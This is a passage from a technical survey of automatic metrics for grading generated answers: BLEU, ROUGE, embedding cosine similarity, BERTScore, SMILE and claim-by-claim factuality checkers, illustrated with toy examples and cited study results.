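Krishna and colleagues also tested the effect of length by cutting off their system's answers. The first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4, and the full answers, about 187 tokens, scored 24.4. Repeating the first tenth ten times raised its score only to 18.2, so length helped mainly when it added new words. Against a three-word reference, the same increase in length would have cut the score sharply. ROUGE can therefore favour either a terse or a wordy system, depending on how long the references are.

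### What the evidence for BLEU covers

BLEU and ROUGE are appealing because they need no human graders or neural network, cost almost nothing to compute, and give the same result every time for the same texts and settings. Anyone can check a surprising score by hand. Scores from model judges, by contrast, can change when the provider updates the model.

In practice, the settings often differ. Post scored the output of one translation system with several common ways of splitting text into words and found differences of up to 1.8 points for a single language pair, more than many papers report as an improvement. He released SacreBLEU, a program that prepares the reference itself and prints the settings it used. Three years later, *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers still compared their BLEU scores with figures copied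 from other papers without knowing how those papers had split the text.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) examines whether BLEU predicts quality, using 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as an AIDS drug's effect on viral load. This is a useful substitute for measuring the drug's effect on patients' lives only if it reliably predicts that effect. Following criteria from medical research, he classed correlations of at least 0.85 as high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and the rest as low or negative.

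Most correlations were medium or high only when comparing whole translation systems. They were poor for individual translations and for systems that generate text for other purposes. Reiter concludes that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", but not using it outside translation, to score individual texts, or as the main evidence that a method works.

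Even in translation between English and German, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 into English and from −0.43 to 0.83 into German across ten yearly evaluations of news translation. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative.

Some of the high correlations may also overstate how well the scores work. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed that these correlations are very sensitive to outliers. If one system is much worse than all the others, a score can correlate strongly with human judgment by rating that system low, even if it orders the rest almost at random. This fits a finding in the review by Oliva and colleagues that word-overlap scores are better at identifying poor systems than at telling good ones from mediocre ones. The review also reports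 contradictory findings about ROUGE. In one study of news summaries, ROUGE-1 agreed least with human judgment and ROUGE-4 most, while a study on another dataset found ROUGE-1 the best.

In Chen and Cherry's data, BLEU agreed with people more closely when ranking systems than when comparing single translations. For pairs of translations into English, Kendall's tau between BLEU and human preferences was 0.165 without smoothing and 0.236 with the best smoothing method, so even at its best BLEU gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in only about 62% of pairs. When Chen and Cherry averaged the same sentence scores for each system, the rank correlation with the human ranking of systems was 0.887, with or without smoothing. Smoothing thus helps a little with single sentences but doesn't make BLEU reliable for scoring them.

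Recent studies of translation found less support for BLEU than Reiter did. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU agreed with human judgments hardly better than chance for Spanish-to-Esperanto translations, and moderately for Esperanto-to-Spanish. Metrics trained to predict translation quality did much better, although their training hadn't included Esperanto. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three models. For Hausa, BLEU ranked Claude first and GPT-4o second, while people preferred GPT-4o. For Fongbe, people rated these two almost equally (1.03 and 1.05), but BLEU gave Claude 4.97 and GPT-4o 1.87. Three systems are too few for a general conclusion, but the Fongbe scores show that BLEU can differ widely between systems without a noticeable difference in quality.

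The annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose evaluations supplied much of the evidence on BLEU, now relies mainly on other methods. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combines trained metrics with model judges. It uses chrF++, which measures word and character overlap, for translation into Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the newer metrics agree poorly with one another.

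Scoring a single answer to a question meets few of the conditions under which BLEU worked:

- **Whole test sets.** BLEU's good results are for systems, over many sentences, and not for single texts.
- **Texts long enough to contain 4-grams.** Most translated sentences are, but a name or a date usually isn't.
- **Similar outputs.** A source sentence largely fixes what a translation must say and roughly how long it should be. A question leaves both open, and chat models differ greatly in how much they add.
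- **Several references.** These would help with dates and names, but they can't cover every way of putting a fact into a sentence.

Longer answers avoid the problem of missing 4-grams but not the other problems. *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* (Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues, 2024) compared ROUGE-2 with human ratings of multi-sentence answers to biomedical questions on four criteria. The correlations were low, from 0.13 for repetition to 0.41 for precision, the share of an answer's information that the reference answers also contain. BLEU and ROUGE are easiest to defend for comparing two versions of one system over a large set of questions, with the same answering prompt and similar answer lengths.

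## Embedding cosine similarity and BERTScore

Researchers turned to embeddings because word-based scores can't detect when different words have the same meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares only one word with the reference. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, or *vectors*. The vectors for "foreign" and "imported" are similar, so a score based on them can credit the match.

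### Computing the two scores

A *sentence encoder* is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. It first produces a vector for each word or piece of a word, then *pools* these vectors into one. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early and widely copied design, takes their mean by default. If the word vectors are h₁ to hₙ, the text vector is

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The cosine similarity of two text vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

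cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "7" has the vector (1, 0), "8" has (0.6, 0.8), "May" and "2023" both have (0.8, 0.6), and every other word has (0, 1). All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two words is their dot product, which is 0.6 for "7" and "8".

The word vectors of the reference, "7 May 2023", add up to (2.6, 1.2), and those of C, "8 May 2023", add up to (2.2, 2.0). The cosine between these sums is 8.12 / (2.86 × 2.97), or 0.95. Averaging the vectors would give the same result, because dividing each sum by three doesn't change its direction. B, the correct full sentence, has seven more words, which bring its sum to (2.6, 8.2), so its cosine with the reference is only 0.67.

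BERTScore keeps the word vectors separate. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the cosines of these pairs:

- Recall R: for each reference word, take the highest cosine with any candidate word, then average over the reference.
- Precision P: for each candidate word, take the highest cosine with any reference word, then average over the candidate.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

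BERTScore would work like token F1 if identical words had a cosine similarity of 1 and all other pairs had 0, except that several words could match the same partner.

In C, "May" and "2023" match the same words in the reference, each with a similarity of 1. The reference's "7" is closest to "May", at 0.8, so R is 2.8/3, or 0.93. C's "8" is also closest to "May", at 0.96, so P is 2.96/3, or 0.99. BERTScore's F1 is 0.96. The wrong digit lowers the score only slightly because BERTScore matches both "7" and "8" with "May" rather than with each other.

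| Candidate | Correct? | Cosine, toy vectors | BERTScore F1, toy vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "May 7, 2023" | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: "8 May 2023" | no | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | no | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| B: full sentence, right date | yes | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| D: B plus an invented brother | right date, false detail | 0.61 | 0.82 |

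These vectors are invented, so the table illustrates the calculation but doesn't predict a real encoder's scores. In a real encoder, a word's vector also depends on the words around it. Still, the toy scores rank the candidates almost the same way as token F1. Replacing words with vectors therefore doesn't by itself remove the penalty for length or the credit for a nearly identical wrong answer.

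BERTScore has an optional weighting that makes rare words count more. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. In a test with many dates from 2023, this would reduce the weight of "2023" relative to "7". But words that occur in no reference get the highest weight, so the extra words in a chatty answer can lower its precision further.

### Training for relatedness

An encoder's similarity scores depend on how it was trained. *Sentence-BERT* describes training on triplets of a sentence, a second sentence whose embedding should be close to the first, and a third whose embedding should be farther away. If the third sentence is about something else, the network can distinguish it by topic alone, so this training does little to separate two sentences that give different dates for the same visit.

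In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took model-written answers to questions from NQ-Open and kept those that contained a reference answer word for word. A language model then replaced the key fact in each answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the wording alone. For example, it changed "Charles Darwin" to "Alfred Wallace" in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859". Across 1,000 pairs of original and altered answers, the encoder sentence-t5-large gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.91.

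A grader with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept many of these wrong answers. But the figure doesn't show how much higher two correct answers would score, so it can't establish that the encoder fails to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of whether language models recognize named people, measured the cosine similarity between each model's description of a person and a reference description. The mean was 0.88 for 84,518 answers that a model judge accepted as showing recognition, and 0.80 for 43,831 that it did not. Scores in the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles the real one if it names the right field.

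Embedding similarity is particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. "Company X's market share grew by 2%" and "Company X's market share grew by 20%" describe the same event but report very different results. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial sentences like these and found that the models generally struggled to capture the numerical details.

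*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) constructed short statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine. It arranged them in pairs with similar surface features, so that grouping by wording would give different results from grouping by correctness or type of mistake. The embeddings mainly reflected the surface features.

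### The question is missing

The encoder is usually given the reference and candidate answers but not the question. Suppose a system answers "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 8, 2023", and the reference is the same sentence with May 7. This answer is wrong if the question was when she went, but if the question was where she went in May, it contains the right answer plus a wrong date. The cosine similarity is the same for both questions.

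Adding the question may not help much. Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to detect unreliable answers by comparing repeated responses. Including the question raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.759, a small gain that appeared in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that leaving out the question causes some errors, but that the encoder's training matters more.

### Pooling and the deciding word

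Pooling can hide a difference between two texts when they share many other words. With the toy vectors, "7" and "8" alone have a cosine of 0.60. The cosine is 0.95 for "7 May 2023" and "8 May 2023", and 0.998 for two versions of sentence B that differ only in the day. It rises because the day makes up a smaller share of the pooled vector in a longer text, even though the error is equally serious.

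BERTScore also dilutes errors because it averages over words. If nine words in a ten-word answer match the reference perfectly and the wrong word's closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.8, precision falls only to 0.98.

A similar problem affects correct answers surrounded by other material. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* by treating a text's vector as the mean of its sentence vectors. Let the text have k sentences, each with a vector of length 1, and let d be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of them. The average cosine between the sentences and the whole text is then

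√(1 − d(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences with d = 0.5, the result is 0.74. So even if one sentence repeats the reference exactly, its cosine with the full answer will typically be well below 1. If the sentence embeddings all point in the same direction, d is 0 and adding sentences doesn't lower the cosine. By this account, the variety of the text lowers the cosine more than its length does. Restating one fact several times should therefore lower a chatbot's score less than adding background and caveats on other subjects.

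Real encoders process the whole text together instead of averaging separate sentences, so Gao and colleagues also checked the relationship with a real encoder. They joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and compared the embedding of each combined text with those of its parts. The distance between them tended to be greater when the sentences were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

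Pooling may be less damaging than the toy example suggests. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) tested how often averaging makes texts with different sets of word vectors look alike, and found modern text encoders fairly robust to this. One reason is that the word vectors within a text lie close together, so the mean represents them well. This is evidence against a general loss of information, but it doesn't show that changing a single digit has much effect on the final cosine.

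### Score ranges and thresholds

Many encoders give fairly high cosine similarities to unrelated texts, so most of their scores fall in a narrow range. This range is higher for some encoders than for others.

Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a rescaled range of 0 to 1, 24.5% of the pairs had ratings of 0.8 or higher. The table shows four of the encoders. The last two columns give the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

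| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Truly similar among accepted | Same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

E5-base ordered the pairs better than any other encoder but was among the worst at a threshold of 0.8. For pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold from one paper therefore does not carry over to a different encoder.

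Tacheny's remedy is to *calibrate* each encoder by fitting an increasing function that converts its cosines into estimates of human ratings. One threshold then works similarly for all six encoders. The function never reverses the order of two pairs, so it can't correct an encoder that scores a wrong answer above a right one. The estimates also didn't match human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions. And the ratings measure sentence similarity, so grading answers would require new ratings of correctness.

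BERTScore has the same problem with its range. Zhang and colleagues recommend a rescaling that works like kappa's correction for chance. They compute the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and replace each score x with (x − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.93 becomes 0.53. The rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their ranking.

Cosine similarity and BERTScore can both give unusable accuracy figures when the threshold for a correct answer is arbitrary. *SMILE* (Kendre, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied a cut-off of 0.67 to several scores on nine question-answering datasets. With BERTScore, between 93% and 100% of the answers passed on every dataset. With cosine similarity, almost none passed on the three video datasets, and between 20% and 51% passed on the three text datasets. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted between 19% and 92%, depending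 on the dataset.

*A-VERT* (2025) avoids choosing a threshold by ranking several target texts by their similarity to the answer. For the running example, the targets might be "7 May 2023" and "8 May 2023", and C would be closer to the second. But this requires a list of plausible wrong answers, which most question-answering datasets don't provide.

### What a learned cosine means

Another, more basic objection is that the cosine of learned embeddings may not measure similarity at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise this objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They study *matrix factorization*, a method that recommendation systems use to predict which items a user will like. It learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

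Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 1). The predicted interest is 4 for the first film and 2 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we double the films' first number and halve their second, and do the reverse for the user, the films become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the user becomes (1.5, 2). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.88.

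Under one common training objective, the original and rescaled vectors are equally good solutions, so the data don't determine the cosine. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues find a rescaling that gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common objective does produce a unique cosine, but they leave open whether it is the best measure of similarity.

Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where several training techniques affect the scale of the vectors at once, but they don't demonstrate this for text encoders. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the ambiguity disappears if training itself fixes all vectors at length 1. That would rule out the rescaling in the film example. He adds that modern sentence encoders are normally trained this way. One of Sentence-BERT's training methods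 does optimize the cosine directly.

This answers the objection for encoders trained on cosines, though their training pairs may not reflect correctness. The objection is stronger against BERTScore, whose word vectors usually come from networks trained to predict missing words. That task doesn't require the cosine between two words' vectors to measure how well one word can replace the other, so the evidence that BERTScore works is empirical. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did, but they did not test it on question answering.

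### Wording against content

Wording and content are hard to separate in natural examples. A wrong answer often changes one word of the reference, as C does, while a correct one can change most of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) varies them independently. It compares ten texts from each of two tasks with four variants per text. Two variants keep the original decision and two contradict it, and one of each kind stays close to the original wording while the other does not. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on the resulting 80 pairs.

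Cosine similarity distinguished close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. It was worse at distinguishing agreement from contradiction, with AUROCs from 0.440, slightly worse than chance, to 0.815. The AUROCs for agreement versus contradiction were calculated separately for close and distant wording, so differences in wording had little influence on them.

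When he instead compared contradictions in close wording with agreements in distant wording, the AUROC fell to 0 in 13 of 18 tests and to at most 0.04 in the others. Almost every contradiction scored higher than almost every agreement. This resembles comparing C, a nearly identical wrong date, with B, a correct answer in a full sentence.

Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to documents. By default, the grader accepts an answer whose cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of his wrong pairs, and it accepted correct pairs at most 17.5 percentage points more often.

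The best cosine threshold for answers worded like the reference differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best threshold for answers worded differently. A better threshold therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because the cosine alone isn't enough to determine which of the two to use.

The study is small, with 80 pairs and one annotator. The pairs are mostly short software and clinical instructions generated by one model, and none is an answer to a question. The acceptance rates therefore don't estimate how often the grader would fail on real answers, but they show that its default setting can fail badly when two texts have similar wording but different content, or the reverse.

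*Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in BERTScore. The researchers had a language model rewrite reference answers from four datasets, then selected 500 variants, some with the same meaning and some with a changed one. BERTScore was among the best metrics overall. On variants involving negation, however, its AUROC was 0.297 for recall and 0.381 for precision, so it tended to score changed meanings above preserved ones. On changed numbers, a different embedding-based metric had an AUROC of 0.111. The results for each type of change are rough because the 500 variants are spread over eight types, but the failures are consistent with the running example.

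### When embeddings do separate right from wrong

Frias's results also include the best evidence that embeddings contain more than wording. When he compared contradictions with paraphrases that were equally close to the original, the two best encoders reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten pairs of each kind (the 95% interval for the highest is 0.73 to 1.00), but they are well above chance. Some encoders represent the difference in content, though differences in wording usually affect the cosine more.

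Embedding similarity also works better when wrong answers look different from the reference. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared 30,912 generated answers to medical exam questions with the reference answers. The mean cosine similarity was 0.695 for answers that a model judge accepted and 0.284 for those it rejected. This gap is about five times as large as the one for descriptions of people. A likely reason is that a wrong medical answer often names another disease or drug, while an invented biography can use much the same vocabulary as the real one.

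In the medical study, however, simple word recall worked at least as well. Accepted answers contained 71% of the reference's words on average, and rejected ones contained 20.8%. The embeddings were useful there, but the averages don't show that they detected errors that word recall would have missed.

### SMILE: adding a keyword score

Kendre and colleagues designed SMILE to correct two weaknesses of embedding scores, the difference in form between short references and long answers and the low weight of the deciding word. It works in four steps:

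1. A small language model turns the question and reference into a full sentence. For example, the reference "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". This has to be done only once for each dataset.
2. The *sentence score* s compares the candidate with this new sentence. It is (1 + cosine) / 2, which converts the cosine to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The *keyword score* k compares the candidate with the original short reference. It is the average of containment (0 or 1) and the highest similarity between the reference and any n-gram in the candidate, on the same scale as s.
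4. The final score is the weighted average

SMILE = w × s + (1 − w) × k

Kendre and colleagues set w to 0.3 and accept answers from about 0.67. (Their printed formula also halves the total, but that would limit scores to 0.5, which contradicts the stated range of 0 to 1.)

With these settings, if a candidate contains the reference as one of its n-grams, k is 1 and SMILE is at least 0.7. Otherwise, k is at most 0.5 and SMILE is at most 0.65, so a candidate that contains the reference always scores higher than one that doesn't. On the running example, SMILE therefore makes the same mistakes as containment, whatever similarity the encoder computes. In the published results, SMILE's acceptance rate differs from containment's by up to 24 points, so other steps, such as reducing words to their base forms, probably matter too.

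The main test has 225 answers, 25 from each of nine datasets (three text, three image and three video). Four of the paper's authors graded the answers, and their grades agreed well. The table gives the average correlation between each score and the human grades, first with the original short references and then with the full-sentence versions.

| Score | Short references | Full-sentence references |
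|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Containment | 0.59 | – |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The published averages leave out minus signs, so three of the values here are lower than in the paper. Both embedding scores did worse than plain containment, and rewriting the references as sentences lowered their averages further, though the effect varied by dataset. The correlation for cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.81 on a video dataset but fell from 0.66 to 0.20 on the multi-step text questions of HotpotQA. A full-sentence reference resembles a correct long answer more closely, but it also resembles a wrong one about the same subject.

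Most of SMILE's advantage seems to come from its keyword score. According to the paper's text, the keyword score performs well alone and the sentence score does much worse. Their correlations appear to be 0.78 and 0.42 respectively, although the labels are reversed in the results table.

A correlation based on 25 answers per dataset is imprecise, but a larger test also favoured SMILE. On QA-Eval, a collection of about 10,000 human-graded answers to factual questions, SMILE's correlation with the human grades was 0.82. GPT-4o matched this when prompted to extract a short answer before grading.

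## Long answers with missing or false statements

One similarity score can't describe an answer that mixes right, wrong and missing statements. Such an answer needs three separate judgments:

- *Correctness*: what it says on the points the question asks about is right.
- *Completeness*: it covers all of those points.
- *Freedom from false additions*: everything else it says is true.

In the running example, answer C ("8 May 2023") is incorrect, while "May 2023" would be correct but incomplete. Answer D answers the question correctly and completely but adds an invented brother.

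A reference answer helps only partly with these judgments, because it contains only some of the true statements that a good answer could make. When a candidate answer contains a statement that the reference doesn't, comparing the two texts can't show whether that statement is true.

### A false statement that barely changes the score

Suppose the question is "Who was Marie Curie?" and the reference answer makes five statements: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She studied physics in Paris. She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. She won two Nobel Prizes. She died in France in 1934."

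This text has 33 words after SQuAD normalization. The table gives token F1 for candidates that copy it with one change, and for a last candidate that rewords everything: "Curie, a native of Warsaw born in 1867, took a physics degree at the Sorbonne. Working with Pierre, whom she had married, she identified the elements polonium and radium. The Nobel committees honoured her twice. Her life ended on French soil in 1934."

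| Candidate | F1 | Required statements right | Wrong | Missing | False additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three Nobel Prizes" instead of "two" | 0.97 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobel sentence left out | 0.92 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds "She was rejected by the French Academy of Sciences" (true) | 0.89 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds "She was elected to the French Academy of Sciences" (false) | 0.89 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
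| Everything reworded | 0.48 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate with the wrong number of prizes scores highest, with a BLEU-4 of 0.92, and the reworded candidate, which has no faults, scores lowest by far. The candidates with a true addition and a false addition get the same F1 because the additions are equally long and neither matches any more words in the reference.

A wrong word affects the score less as answers get longer. References in *Legal Research Bench* average 536 words. Changing one word in a copy of a reference that long would lower F1 by 0.002, even if the change reversed the legal conclusion.

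### Tests against human grades

In 2023, before chat models became widespread in such tests, Xu and colleagues compared metrics with expert opinion on long answers in seven fields, looking at overall preference, coherence and factuality. A later study cites their work as further evidence that word-overlap scores don't reflect what people prefer.

That later study is *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, by Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025). They collected 5,236 answers from seven models, and people graded 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness (enough relevant information without redundancy). The questions came from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions about Wikipedia pages). The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the human grades, averaged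 over the seven models.

| Score | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o with detailed criteria | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The paper's rows labelled "Average" are not these means, and they give lower correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore on ANTIQUE (−0.08 and −0.24). By either set of averages, both scores were useless on open-ended questions, where a good answer can have little in common with the stored one. On WikiEval they did at least as well as the model judge. Each correlation there rests on only about 50 answers, but the result suggests that similarity can work for long answers when the question largely determines what they should contain.

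On ASQA, the paper also tested a score based on whether the long answer contains stored short answers. Its average correlation was 0.43, more than twice ROUGE-L's and about the same as GPT-4o's with a simpler prompt. Checking for specific required facts was more informative than comparing whole texts.

Xian and colleagues then looked for properties that affected the scores:

- *Length.* ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. Model judges tended the other way. Claude 3.5's scores rose with length on ASQA and WikiEval, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave long answers fewer low scores, a pattern the human grades did not show.
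- *Style.* The researchers measured how rare an answer's words were. On ANTIQUE and WikiEval, human grades had no clear relation to rarity, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore depended on it strongly. GPT-4o with detailed criteria tended to favour rarer words.
- *Question type.* On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated negatively with human grades when the researchers analysed question types separately. The model judges did worst on questions that called for evidence or personal experience.

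A study of botanical questions shows how the reference itself can cause errors. Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, fine-tuned Llama models to answer questions about French plant descriptions. One biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and terminology. The correlations with three of these ratings were:

| Score | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
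|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

BLEU's correlation with each of the five ratings was at most 0.26, and exact match's was at most 0.24. No metric had a correlation above 0.11 with the terminology rating. However, the average accuracy rating was 4.74, so the answers varied little in quality, which alone would keep correlations low. Most answers were also short.

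The paper warns that high-scoring answers can contain serious factual errors, but none of its three printed examples is a false answer. Two are correct answers with low scores. In the first, the model was asked what colour the hairs under the leaflets are, and wrote that "semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs" cover the underside. The expert gave this full marks for accuracy, but its BLEU was 1.7 out of 100 because the reference was "The hairs are white." The second question was about the base of the leaves, but the reference also described their tips. The model described only the base. The expert considered this answer complete, but its BLEU was 8.2.

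The third example is the only high-scoring answer with a fault. The question asked which organs a description mentions. The model's answer left out the peduncle (the flower stalk) but still scored 80 on ROUGE-L and 0.96 on BERTScore. The reference was also incomplete, because it left out the flowers and petals, which appear in both the description and the model's answer.

### Scoring statement by statement

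The alternative is to grade each statement separately:

1. Split the answer into *claims*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
2. Find evidence for each claim in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or web search results.
3. Label the claim as supported or unsupported.
4. Calculate *claim precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.
5. List the points that a good answer should make, and calculate *claim recall*, the share of these points that the answer states correctly.

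If each sentence counts as one claim, the Curie answer with "three Nobel Prizes" has a precision and recall of 4/5. Leaving that sentence out raises precision to 1 and keeps recall at 4/5. The answer with the false addition has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, while the answer with the true addition and the reworded answer score 1 on both. Precision doesn't show whether a false claim concerned a required point, so the grader still has to match the false claims with the list from step 5.

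*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) established this approach for precision. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid graders checked every fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

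The method assumes that the source settles every fact beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, but explanations and advice often don't.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic checkers, which retrieve passages and ask a language model whether each fact is true. The best checker for each system came within 2 points of the human score, but no single checker did so for all three. One was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT, judged individual facts better, but its errors were mostly in accepting unsupported ones, which made its overall scores too high. As with BLEU, a checker can do well on average while getting many individual judgments wrong.

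### Measuring what is missing

Scoring by precision alone favours answers that say very little. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored biographies by several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Training had pushed one version towards one-word answers. It averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest precision, 0.374, while the original model averaged 27.6 claims with a precision of 0.351. Min and colleagues give a subtler example, a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

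A common measure of recall avoids listing the required points. It sets a target number of claims, K, usually the median number that a group of models produces. If S of an answer's claims have support, then

recall = min(1, S / K)

An answer with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60. If the target, K, is 20 supported claims, its recall is 0.75, and F1@K, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. But this recall counts supported claims regardless of whether they include the important ones. It also depends on which models are used to set K. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different group of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

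*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead extracts a list of facts from documents retrieved for the question. A language model rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings determine the fact's weight. *Weighted recall* is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers divided by the total weight of all facts. Suppose Curie's discoveries and Nobel Prizes each have a weight of 1 and the other three statements each have a weight of 0.5. Leaving out the prizes then lowers recall to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, while leaving out her death lowers it to 3/3.5, or 0.86. Without weights, either omission alone gives 0.80.

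They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, which is true of two of their three datasets. On the third, LongFact, which covers 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision.

### How accurate the claim checkers are

Later systems search the web, so they can check more than biographies. SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024) split an answer into claims and search for each one. FIRE (2025) keeps searching until it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore (2025) uses one trained model to split the answer and check its claims in a single step. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse what it finds.

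They compared these systems on 6,954 claims with human labels. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores for finding supported claims and finding unsupported claims, so a system can't do well by accepting every claim. The last column shows how closely a system's claims match the ones people extracted.

| System | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | F1 for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% | 31.0 |
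| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 56.8 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% | 46.6 |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1% | 32.0 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 72.2 | 42.1% | 65.3 |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9% | 74.2 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If 80 of 100 claims have support and a checker accepts all of these plus 36% of the other 20, it reports a precision of 87% instead of the true 80%. A system can get a low splitting score even if its claims are good, because the test matches claims by similar wording and the system may split sentences differently from the annotators. The first two columns cover only the claims that could be matched.

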